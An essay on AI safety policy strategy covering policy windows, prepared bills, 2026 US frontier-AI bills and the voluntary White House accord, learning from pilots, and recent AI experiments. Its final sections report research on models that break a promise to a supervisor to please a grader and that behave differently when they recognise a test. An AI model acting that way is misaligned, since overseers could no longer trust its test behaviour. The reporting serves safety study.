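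Lawmakers can also write a rule mainly to produce evidence, but the evidence helps only if someone has time to use it. On Green-Lowe's timetable, a popular bill would take more than two years to become working rules, and their effects would take longer to appear. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 or 2028, there would be little or no time to correct a mistake. Lindblom's argument depends on correcting errors fairly quickly, so the short deadline that makes Green-Lowe want to act now also makes it harder to learn from the result.

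Green-Lowe did not expect Congress to move that fast. When a commenter suggested preparing legislation and discussing it with lawmakers so that it would be ready to use in a crisis, Green-Lowe answered that this had been the Center's main strategy. Its staff had also urged Congress to pass the bill immediately, without much hope that it would.

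## The case for preparing proposals and waiting for the right moment

Green-Lowe's group drafted a bill for use in a crisis, but also asked Congress to pass it immediately. Others would only prepare for now. They share the analysts' worry that a premature law or campaign can do lasting damage, and the activists' view that policy windows, or chances to pass a good law, are rare and short. So they would draft proposals, build institutions and contacts with lawmakers, and save their political capital (the goodwill and attention that a campaign uses up) until events open a window.

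A shelf-ready proposal is a policy drafted in detail and kept until lawmakers want one. Writing it takes little effort. If they never do, the writers lose some of their time, which is a much smaller loss than a failed campaign can cause.

### How windows open and close

The idea of a policy window comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he used 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to try to explain why some subjects suddenly got attention while others waited for years.

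Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently of each other. People notice problems through statistics, accidents and complaints. Specialists work on proposals, often before anyone has a problem those proposals could solve. Politics changes with elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A new law becomes likely when somebody connects the three by presenting politicians who have a reason to act with a workable proposal for a problem that people are worried about.

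Windows close when the event fades from the news, when sympathetic officials leave, or when a first attempt fails and nobody wants to put effort into another. They can also close because people feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done little about it. Preparation guards only against a window opening when nobody has a proposal ready.

The economist Milton Friedman made the same point in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Friedman had argued for floating exchange rates in 1953, when the major currencies had fixed rates. The fixed-rate system broke down in the early 1970s, and governments let their currencies float.

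Friedman spent those twenty years arguing for the idea in public, and Kingdon also thought that proposals need a long period of "softening up". Their supporters give speeches, hold hearings and introduce bills they don't expect to pass, so that the idea is familiar when its time comes. They also revise the proposals when critics object. Neither author therefore gives much support to writing a bill privately and holding it back until the right moment.

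Kingdon's model is also better at explaining past laws than at predicting new ones. A policy window is easy to identify after a law has passed, but someone who plans to wait for one has to recognise it while it is open.

### Institutions before rules

Leicht's 2024 essay applies this thinking to AI. Safety advocates used the window that ChatGPT opened in 2022 to push for binding rules, but Leicht thought the window was too small for that. Two years later, California's bill had failed, President Biden's executive order on AI was in danger, and the European Union had passed its AI Act but used up a lot of goodwill doing so. Leicht doubted that this work had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely, and thought some of it had damaged advocates' credibility.

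The exception was the government AI safety institutes. Leicht argued that they had built expertise, had mostly stayed out of party politics, and had met little resistance when governments founded them because they imposed few rules on industry. Leicht expected lawmakers to listen to an established government body when the next window opened, and so would have used the first window to get these institutes funding and a secure legal basis.

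The advice depends on another window opening. Leicht accepts that advocates who believed 2022 was their only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder.

Events since then partly support the argument. The American institute outlived Biden's order and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One of the bills before Congress in December 2026 would give it large new powers, and expanding an existing agency is probably easier than founding one in the middle of a crisis. But the institute was created in the same burst of activity in 2023 as the executive order. If advocates had held back then to save their political capital, it might never have been created.

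### A bill without its authors

The Center for AI Policy had prepared more thoroughly than most. Its model bill would have set up a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors to evaluate the models. The bill also covered AI hardware security, companies' liability for harm, and emergency powers for the government. Since Congress was unlikely to pass such an ambitious bill in normal times, the center also drafted smaller ones on whistleblowers, cybersecurity, and companies' planning for frontier models. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, partly so that offices would already know them when a critical moment came.

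The Center ran out of money and closed in 2025, about a year before the kind of crisis it had been preparing for. Mistakes such as hiring too quickly may have put donors off. But any group with this strategy will find it hard to raise money, because between crises it can show donors only meetings and a bill that hasn't passed.

Before the closure, a staff member compiled internal documents for any group that wanted to try again. That preserves the bill's text, but the text also has to be kept up to date. A 2024 draft that gave new powers to the US AI Safety Institute would have had the agency's name wrong a year later. Thresholds set in dollars or computing power go out of date as training gets cheaper, and the office meant to update those in the Center's bill would exist only once Congress had passed the bill. Relationships with congressional staff probably decay faster than the text, since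 staff change jobs often and somebody has to start again with their successors.

So a proposal needs someone to maintain it until there is a chance to get it adopted. In 2026, most of the proposals that were ready to use belonged to members of Congress, who have their own staff and can reintroduce a bill every two years, or to AI companies, which can pay lobbyists indefinitely. This is awkward for safety advocates, because whoever maintains a draft also decides what goes into it.

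### What lawmakers reached for in 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems over the summer, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The head of one of Anthropic's safety teams publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

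Several lawmakers responded by promoting bills they had already written. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill, written with a Republican colleague, that would require companies to build in a "kill switch" for humans to use. Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had revived such proposals, and that the parties now cooperate mostly in crises.

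The FRONTIER Act was the most detailed of the existing bills. It would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk. The bill was originally part of a much broader draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. Obernolte introduced it separately on July 23, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

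Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune began talks on a new AI safety bill. People close to the talks said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). The senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the parties did not yet agree on the bill (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

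None of these bills, old or new, became law that autumn. The FRONTIER Act is the best test of the case for preparation, because it had a finished text and sponsors from both parties when the public became alarmed. But Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November midterm elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposal were in place but the political conditions were not, and a better draft would not have changed that.

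Instead, on September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a decision to stick to self-regulation. The accord contained four commitments, including internal controls and independent audits, but no dates.

The dates followed in early December. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

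The accord was not a version of any of the prepared bills, although outside audits had been on Muehlhauser's list in 2023 and in the Center's model bill. That fits Friedman's remark if "ideas" can be as general as "audit them", but it gives less support to drafting policies in detail. Audits are also such an obvious idea to borrow from finance that the White House may not have needed AI strategists to suggest them.

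Kingdon's model also gives a reason to worry about the accord, since lawmakers might have decided that the problem was now under control. So far they haven't, and by early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

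- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

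The MONITOR Act looks a lot like the Center's old model bill, with its licences and independent evaluators. But the resemblance does not show that anyone in Schiff's office had read the Center's text. Hashim and colleagues see a closer precedent in the Trump administration's practice, which the bill would in effect turn into law.

It is also unclear how much time a finished draft would have saved. In mid-September, more than a dozen advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter that asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further, but included no bill text. If the offices behind the SAFE AI Act started work after the September alarm, they needed less than three months to turn demands like these into a draft. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, so shortening that delay would matter more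 than saving a few weeks on drafting.

Close observers disagreed about whether the window was open. On September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called it "essentially shut" until the midterms. A month later, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) said it felt wide open. Both may have been right, since a Congress about to go home can still prepare bills for the next one. Democrats take control in January 2027, and some of them had already been planning a special House committee on AI. This fits the brief opening after the midterms that Leicht forecast in a later essay, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026). Advocates who treated the September panic as their one chance would have used up their political capital on lawmakers who were about to leave for six weeks.

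### Drafts that nobody has attacked

The main objection to holding back a proposal is that its faults stay hidden. The people who draft it tend to check for problems they have already thought of, while opponents are motivated to find the others. If opponents first read it during a crisis, there may be no time to fix it.

Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors had a narrower bill ready seven weeks later, and by December Trahan had a version that would leave stronger state laws in place. But Obernolte, who co-led the original, had not formally joined the new one. Publishing the draft showed the sponsors who objected to what, but it could not give them a text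 that suited everyone, because replacing state laws with a national standard is a fault to many Democrats and a large part of the appeal to many Republicans.

Anthropic's draft bill fits the objection better, because the company showed it to lawmakers privately. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Politico obtained the draft in October, and these details come from a summary of its report, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

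Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill. Hashim argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. The company promised changes within four days of the leak, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Anthropic had been promoting the underlying framework to lawmakers since June, so the general ideas were not new. The legal wording caused the outcry, which suggests that circulating a summary is a poor substitute for letting people read the bill. But the critics may not have found a mistake. Hashim thought the draft served Anthropic's business interests, and if so, its drafters may have known what the high threshold would do.

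The people who attacked this draft were advocates of AI safety, who would normally be the company's allies on regulation. Authors can therefore get tough criticism without provoking the industry by showing the full text to people who share their aim but distrust their judgement. Members of Congress can do this more publicly by releasing a "discussion draft" for comment before introducing the bill, as the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act did. This risks more opposition than keeping the text private, since opponents can read it too and start organising, but much less than a campaign for votes.

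Even a hostile reader would miss some faults in a proposal. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, and under the White House accord companies hire their own auditors. Critics can predict that such auditors will go easy on their clients, but supporters can answer that companies' financial accounts are audited in much the same way. The audits under the accord could give Congress some evidence of how lenient such auditors are before it votes on any of the three bills, if the auditors finish in time and the companies share the findings with outsiders.

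## Which strategic questions action can answer

To learn by acting, people need results that arrive in time and that outsiders can see, which is also what Congress needs from the accord's audits. They also need to be able to tell whether their action caused the result, since a company that tightens its security after an audit may have planned to do so anyway. And they need to recover from a bad result well enough to use what they learned.

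Strategists ask at least six questions about a measure like the reporting duty, and acting helps answer some of them much more than others.

| Question | Does the result arrive in time? | Can people see it? | Can they trace it to the action? | Can they survive a bad result? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will lawmakers listen? | Yes, within weeks or months | Mostly | Partly | Usually, if the approach is private |
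| Will companies comply? | Yes, within about a year | Only if someone checks | Fairly well | Usually |
| Does the rule work once in force? | Perhaps, after a year or more | Common effects, but not rare ones | Only with a good comparison | Yes, if the rule is narrow or expires |
| How do AI models behave? | Yes, within hours or months | Mostly | Very well | Usually, in a contained test |
| Does the policy lower long-run risk? | Probably not | Hardly | Hardly | Perhaps not |
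| What should people value? | No result would settle it | No | No | Does not apply |

### Lawmakers, companies and AI models

Advocates who want to know whether lawmakers will listen can ask for a meeting. An offer to sponsor their bill is better evidence than kind words from staff, because sponsors put their own reputation at risk. It is easy to see how a senator voted but harder to tell why. A senator may support the bill because of last week's cyberattack or a bargain over farm subsidies, and an advocate who has just rewritten the pitch may wrongly credit the new wording. Advocates usually lose the goodwill of only one office when a private meeting goes badly, while a public defeat can harden opponents across the legislature.

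A voluntary pilot can only partly show whether companies will comply. If all the participants send their reports on time, the agency learns that the forms are workable, but not what a company with something to hide would do, because that company probably wouldn't have volunteered. Even under a binding law, the agency can't tell an unreported training run from no run at all without a separate source, such as records of chip sales or electricity use. With that source, officials can fairly easily tell whether the law changed companies' behaviour. If many training runs fell just below the reporting threshold after the law took effect, and few had before, the law would be the most likely cause.

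Companies can also comply perfectly with a rule that doesn't work. The reporting duty works if officials hear about a dangerous model early enough to act. An agency can count late reports and unanswered questions in its first year, but dangerous models should be much rarer, so it may go years without encountering one. Comparing states with and without the law may not help much either, because a large AI company might follow the strictest state's procedures everywhere.

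AI models are much easier to experiment on than legislatures. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change one sentence in its instructions and see the effect, usually without much danger if they keep the model contained. The main difficulty is that later models may behave differently. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* points out that if the world ever faces a substantial risk of catastrophe from AI, AI will already have transformed it radically. So even when an experiment gives very reliable results about a current model, researchers can still need an argument connecting those results to the danger people care about.

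### Long-run risk and values

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next twenty years is 10% without a reporting law, and an observer thinks the law is equally likely to halve this risk or do nothing. The legislature passes the law, and twenty years go by without a catastrophe. That outcome was 95% likely if the law works and 90% likely if it doesn't, so the observer's confidence that it works should rise from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. A catastrophe, if anyone survived to learn from it, would have been more informative, cutting the observer's confidence to 33%.

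So people have to judge the long-run effect by nearer signs, such as how many incidents companies report. They can also ask what each view of the future predicts for the next few years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* describes a future in which people and organisations largely stay in control of AI, and offers predictions meant to show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. If those predictions fail, strategists will have reason to doubt policies based on that view without waiting for a catastrophe. But successful predictions would be weaker evidence for the view if people who expect AI to escape human control predicted the same thing for those years.

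Action can help people discover what they want. Officials who handle companies' reports for a year may find that they value secrecy more than they expected. But no pilot program can show how much weight to give the interests of people not yet born, or whether humanity would count as extinct if everyone lived on only as a digital copy. Two donors could agree on every effect of a policy and still disagree about whether it was good, because only one counts the copies as survivors. They need to settle that disagreement only if it would change what they fund.

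### A worked example

This example quantifies the difference between learning about near-term effects and learning about long-run risk. In it, a policy is worth either +100 or −100 units, and funders think there is a 55% chance that it is good. If they act now, they get 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10 units on average.

Now suppose they commission a study that is right 60% of the time, whether the policy is good or bad, and go ahead only if the result is favourable. They go ahead with a good policy in 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of cases and with a bad one in 0.45 × 0.40 = 18%, so the average value is 33 − 18 = 15 units. They are right to stop if the result is unfavourable. That result occurs with a good policy in 22% of all cases and with a bad one in 27%, so going ahead anyway would lower the average by 5 units.

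The same steps work for a pilot:

| Choice | Good policy goes ahead | Bad policy goes ahead | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act now | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| Study, right 60% of the time | 33% | 18% | 15 |
| Pilot, right 80% of the time | 44% | 9% | 35 |
| Pilot, right 62% of the time | 34.1% | 17.1% | 17 |

More generally, a method that is right a fraction *q* of the time is worth 100 × (0.55*q* − 0.45(1 − *q*)), or 100*q* − 45. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds one unit. A method that is right more than 50% but less than 55% of the time has no value, because the funders should ignore it and act on their original estimate.

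A pilot might also destroy the option, for example by permanently turning the legislature against the policy. If that happens with probability *d* and leaves the funders with nothing, the 80% pilot is worth 35 × (1 − *d*). This equals the study's 15 units when *d* = 20/35, or about 57%. Even a pilot with a 50% chance of destroying the option would therefore be better than the study, which looks like a strong argument for acting.

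But a pilot that is 80% reliable about a policy's near-term effects may be much less reliable about its long-run effects. Suppose the two effects point the same way 70% of the time. The pilot's result is then right about the long run if it is right about the near term and the effects agree, or if it is wrong about the near term and they disagree. If the pilot's errors are independent of whether the effects agree, this happens in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. The pilot is now worth 17 units, only 2 more than the study. The study is the better choice when 17 × (1 − *d*) is less than 15, which means *d* is greater than 2/17, or about 12%.

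If the near-term and long-run effects agree less than two-thirds of the time, the study is the better choice even if the pilot is completely safe. But if further analysis could find a near-term measure that agreed with the long-run effect 90% of the time, the same pilot would be right 74% of the time and worth 29 units. That is a gain of 12 units, compared with the 5 that the study added to acting immediately. Analysts may therefore do more good by working out what a pilot should measure than by trying to judge the policy themselves.

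The calculation favors pilots by assuming that a failed one leaves the funders no worse off than doing nothing would. If ruining the option also caused 20 units of damage, for example by discrediting related policies, the break-even points would fall from 57% to 36% and from 12% to 5%.

The 60% figure may be generous to the study too. Nobody can check how often strategic studies correctly judge whether a long-run effect is good or bad, for the same reason that nobody can check it for pilots. Muehlhauser's view of subsidies for the American AI industry reversed within a year, so 60% looks far from guaranteed. If the true figure is 55%, the study adds nothing, and the funders have lost the time it took.

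### Evidence from factories and laboratories

Manufacturers face a milder version of this choice when they decide how thoroughly to test a new machine before installing it. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examined what early use revealed about two machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. Users had run into 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and had a known cause, and 22 of these had surprised both the users and the designers.

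In 15 of the 22 cases, the information needed to foresee the problem already existed while the engineers were designing the machine. For example, the factory had sent them green sample boards, so they built a camera system that worked on green boards but failed on light yellow ones. The factory's staff knew that the colours varied but didn't realise this would interest the engineers.

In ten of the 15 cases, the designers themselves had the information. For example, they knew that the factory used solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory to avoid the cost of complying with rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the mounds of paste pushed components sideways.

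The engineers might have caught these problems by thinking more, but they would have had to consider a huge number of details, such as a circuit board's weight, shape and flexibility. The board's colour mattered only because the designers had chosen a particular camera and lighting. When the factory ran the machine, it failed in an obvious way, and the engineers could work back to the cause. Some faults in a reporting law would show up the same way, such as a form that nobody can fill in, but if the law made a catastrophe slightly more likely, there would be no visible failure to investigate.

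The other seven surprises came from changes people made after the machines were in place. In one case, engineers thinned the plastic coating on the boards for an unrelated reason, and the inspection machine's laser began to pick up the metal underneath. More often, users who had worked with a machine for a while wanted it to do something new. Von Hippel and Tyre contrast this with the design of the first supersonic aircraft. Its engineers did not know all the stresses it would face, but they could rely on those stresses staying the same during the project. AI companies can change how they train models in response to a reporting law, so a successful first year would not show that the law still worked in its fifth.

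Most of the mismatches present from the start came to light within a month of installation, while improvements based on users' experience came later. A short pilot could therefore reveal many of a rule's practical faults, but officials would have to keep reviewing the rule to catch the rest.

The count of 22 surprises out of 27 is weak evidence about how much designers can foresee, because the sample includes only problems that remained after installation and leaves out every fault the engineers had already found and fixed. Von Hippel and Tyre also expect designers to put more effort into prediction when failure is expensive, as with nuclear power plants. Advocates could apply the same rule by thinking longest about the steps where a mistake would do the most harm.

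Experience alone may not teach much. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that chipmakers improved through deliberate efforts to raise the share of usable chips and cut costs, rather than just by making more chips. Some of what they learned applied only to the plant where they developed the process, so they effectively lost it when they moved production. Similarly, a state agency might learn a lot about handling reports from companies it knows well, but a federal agency might be able to use only part of it.

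A laboratory still has some advantages over a factory. Tyre and von Hippel (1997) found in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* that each setting offered different clues to a problem and different ideas and resources for solving it. That is a reason to move back and forth between the two. How much work belongs in the laboratory seems to depend on how good the underlying theory is.

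*Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning* (Pisano, 1994) compared 23 projects in which drug companies developed manufacturing processes. For traditional chemical drugs, which had deep theoretical and practical knowledge behind them, companies that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments finished sooner. For biotechnology drugs, whose production was often more of an art than a science, more emphasis on the laboratory did not seem to save time.

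The sample is small and doesn't show that the biotechnology companies would have learned faster in the factory. Laboratory experiments are also a form of action, so the comparison is about how much people can learn away from the place where the result matters. Still, it suggests that strategists should approach questions differently depending on how much theory they have. They have fairly good theory about how much computing power a training run needs, and can estimate on paper how many runs a threshold would cover. But they may learn much less from a tabletop exercise on how legislators will feel about AI safety after a bitter fight over a bill, because there is very little theory to draw on.

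Even poor theory can help people decide where to begin. *Looking forward and looking backward* (Gavetti and Levinthal, 2000) used computer simulations to study how planning and experience work together. The simulated decision-makers searched a landscape in which each spot was a combination of choices that a firm could make, and the height of the ground was how well the firm would do. They had a crude map that showed only a few of the landscape's many dimensions, but it was a powerful guide to where they should start, and they could then learn from experience.

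The decision-makers in Gavetti and Levinthal's simulations had two advantages that AI strategists lack. Their mental model was a simplified version of the real payoffs, whereas a strategist's model may rate a bad option as a good one. They could also learn from experience whether a change had made their results better or worse. A strategist who starts with a bad strategy and can't see its long-run results could keep making it worse for years.

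### Better concepts or simulated societies

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks people can develop a much better understanding of AI safety strategy. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he believes that science advances by developing new concepts that fit together into a new way of describing a subject, and that people working on AI safety made serious strategic errors because they failed to recognise this.

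Ngo applies this to sign uncertainty. Many people in the field acknowledge that their movement may have sped up AI development and turned the Trump administration against AI safety, but Ngo sees almost nobody trying to work out how to systematically avoid such mistakes. Physicists have tested their concepts in many ways, and most of the practical conclusions of Newton's mechanics survived when relativity changed what physicists meant by space and time. AI strategy has no concepts this robust, which would help explain why a single new argument can reverse its advice, as on Bostrom's deliberation ladder. Ngo wants strategists to try to develop something comparable to probability theory, or to do the kind of experimental work that starts a new science.

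A critic of this view replied that past uncertainty about AI governance probably had more to do with politics being chaotic than with poor concepts. Research alone might never remove that uncertainty, the critic argued, and strategists might need something like the ability to run many simulations of societies like ours. Ngo answered that everything looks chaotic until somebody understands it, as the motion of the planets did before Kepler, and that the easiest way to build a simulation is to have a good theory of its subject. The critic said some things really are chaotic, but agreed it was unclear how much of politics is.

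In mathematics, a system is chaotic if tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. The research group AI Impacts points out that this makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence that is even slightly uncertain about the starting point. Averages may still be predictable. Some chaotic systems can also be predicted far ahead, though not indefinitely. Astronomers can predict the planets' positions centuries ahead but not hundreds of millions of years ahead.

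Strategists mostly need to know how a law would turn out on average. A law can be a good bet even if nobody can foresee its effect in a particular country. But if politics is chaotic, a single trial is weak evidence about the average. Suppose a law would improve the outcome in 55% of societies like ours and worsen it in the rest. A researcher would need results from about 400 societies to distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence, because the gap of five percentage points would then be twice the typical chance error. The United States has only 50 states, and they influence one another. So if the critic is right about chaos, it limits what we can learn from pilots as much as what we can learn from theories.

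The problem is smaller where many people or firms make similar decisions independently. *Models of society are built on models of agents*, another LessWrong post, observes that large numbers make many systems predictable, including industrial processes. Tax authorities, for example, can forecast how thousands of small businesses will respond to a new form. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and a president or committee chair can decide what happens to a bill, so individual decisions average out much less.

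The critic also thought that people could act on the danger from AI while still far from certain about it. The same is true of sign uncertainty. In the worked example, a study that was wrong 40% of the time still raised the policy's value by half. Better concepts could be useful long before they made politics predictable, particularly if they helped strategists tell which near-term results are a good guide to the long run.

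## What experiments on AI have told strategists

Experiments on AI can test beliefs that the case for a reporting law depends on, such as how dangerous current models are, but they can't show what the law would do. A disappointing result rarely turns anyone against a bill. In two recent trials, experts predicted the result and were badly wrong.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many strategists worry that AI will help people with little training make biological weapons, partly because models have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also help novices do physical lab work.

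In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

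The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI would succeed and 12% of those without it. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded.

The trial still found signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and those who succeeded with AI typically did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn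 by watching someone do it.

How much this trial should change a strategist's mind depends on what they believed before. Anyone whose case for strict controls assumed that mid-2025 models would make novices three or four times as successful should have become less confident. But a doubling would also worry many governments, and the trial gave little reassurance about an effect of that size. So few people finished the tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

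### Programmers who thought they were faster

Strategists also want to know how much AI speeds up software work, because AI companies that write code faster may build the next models sooner and leave everyone less time to prepare. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, they then chose at random whether the programmer could use AI.

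Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of almost 40%.

The forecasters were therefore wrong about whether AI helped at all, the kind of mistake that people worried about sign uncertainty fear most. Even after using the tools on real tasks, the programmers still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. The slowdown became clear only from a comparison with tasks done without AI.

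The sample was small, and the plausible range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects unusually well, so they may have had less to gain from AI than most. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up even these programmers.

That probably happened within a year. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though neither result excluded a small slowdown. METR (2026) thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. More programmers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they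 didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

METR's best method stopped working well as people came to depend on the tools. Surveying people is easier but less reliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR had reasons to doubt such answers. Its own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value to their work than any other group, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

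### Models that follow the grader

AI companies train many of their models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some researchers worry that this teaches a model to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, even when its developers want something else. Ordinary tests seldom reveal whether a model has learned this, because graders usually reward what the developers want.

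*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If beliefs about the grader don't affect the model's behaviour, the two copies should be equally likely to choose what they believe OpenAI's leaders prefer.

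The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run. In an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished work broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. In a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

The growing effect of the documents about the grader is unlikely to come from later versions simply absorbing invented documents better. As a check, the researchers also used documents about conflicts that did not involve a grader, such as one between users and OpenAI's leaders. Across 14 programming tests, the effect of these documents changed little during training, while the effect of documents about the grader tended to grow.

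The training run included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. But they turn a theoretical worry into something developers can measure during training. They also weaken the evidence from good behaviour in tests, since a model may be honest only because it predicts that honesty will score well.

### How long a result lasts

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of the biology trial. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models they had tested were at least six months old. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that had disproved a mathematical conjecture and could work alone for very long periods. A reader in December 2026 therefore cannot conclude from the trial that current models give novices little help. Hong and colleagues had also warned against treating the trial as a worst-case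 estimate.

Evidence that a model *cannot* do something goes out of date especially quickly, because the next model may be able to do it. If the AI group had done far better than the other group, the result would probably still hold for later models, unless companies had added effective safeguards. Evidence of bad behaviour can also go out of date, because developers may train the behaviour away.

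If a legislature had exempted AI models from biological safety checks because of the 2025 trial, the exemption could have been out of date before it took effect. A law requiring similar tests of each new generation of models would stay useful for longer. Hong and colleagues also favour ongoing testing over a single decision based on today's models.

Some lessons from these experiments remain useful after the numbers go out of date. METR's first trial is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates, even though the slowdown it measured has probably disappeared. Højmark and colleagues' method can be used on new models, and the trend they found gives developers a reason to keep checking as they do more reinforcement learning.

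### When the test is not the real thing

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues describe models that were asked to choose between a grader's wishes and a user's. One chose the user because it expected that answer to earn a better score. A simple test would have counted this as good behaviour, although the model was still trying to please a grader. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples do not show how common the problem is.

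The researchers trained beliefs into the models partly because a model is more likely to suspect a test when the grader's wishes are in its instructions. But their method still measures behaviour in an artificial programming task, so it cannot show what the same model would do if it had real power and believed nobody was checking.

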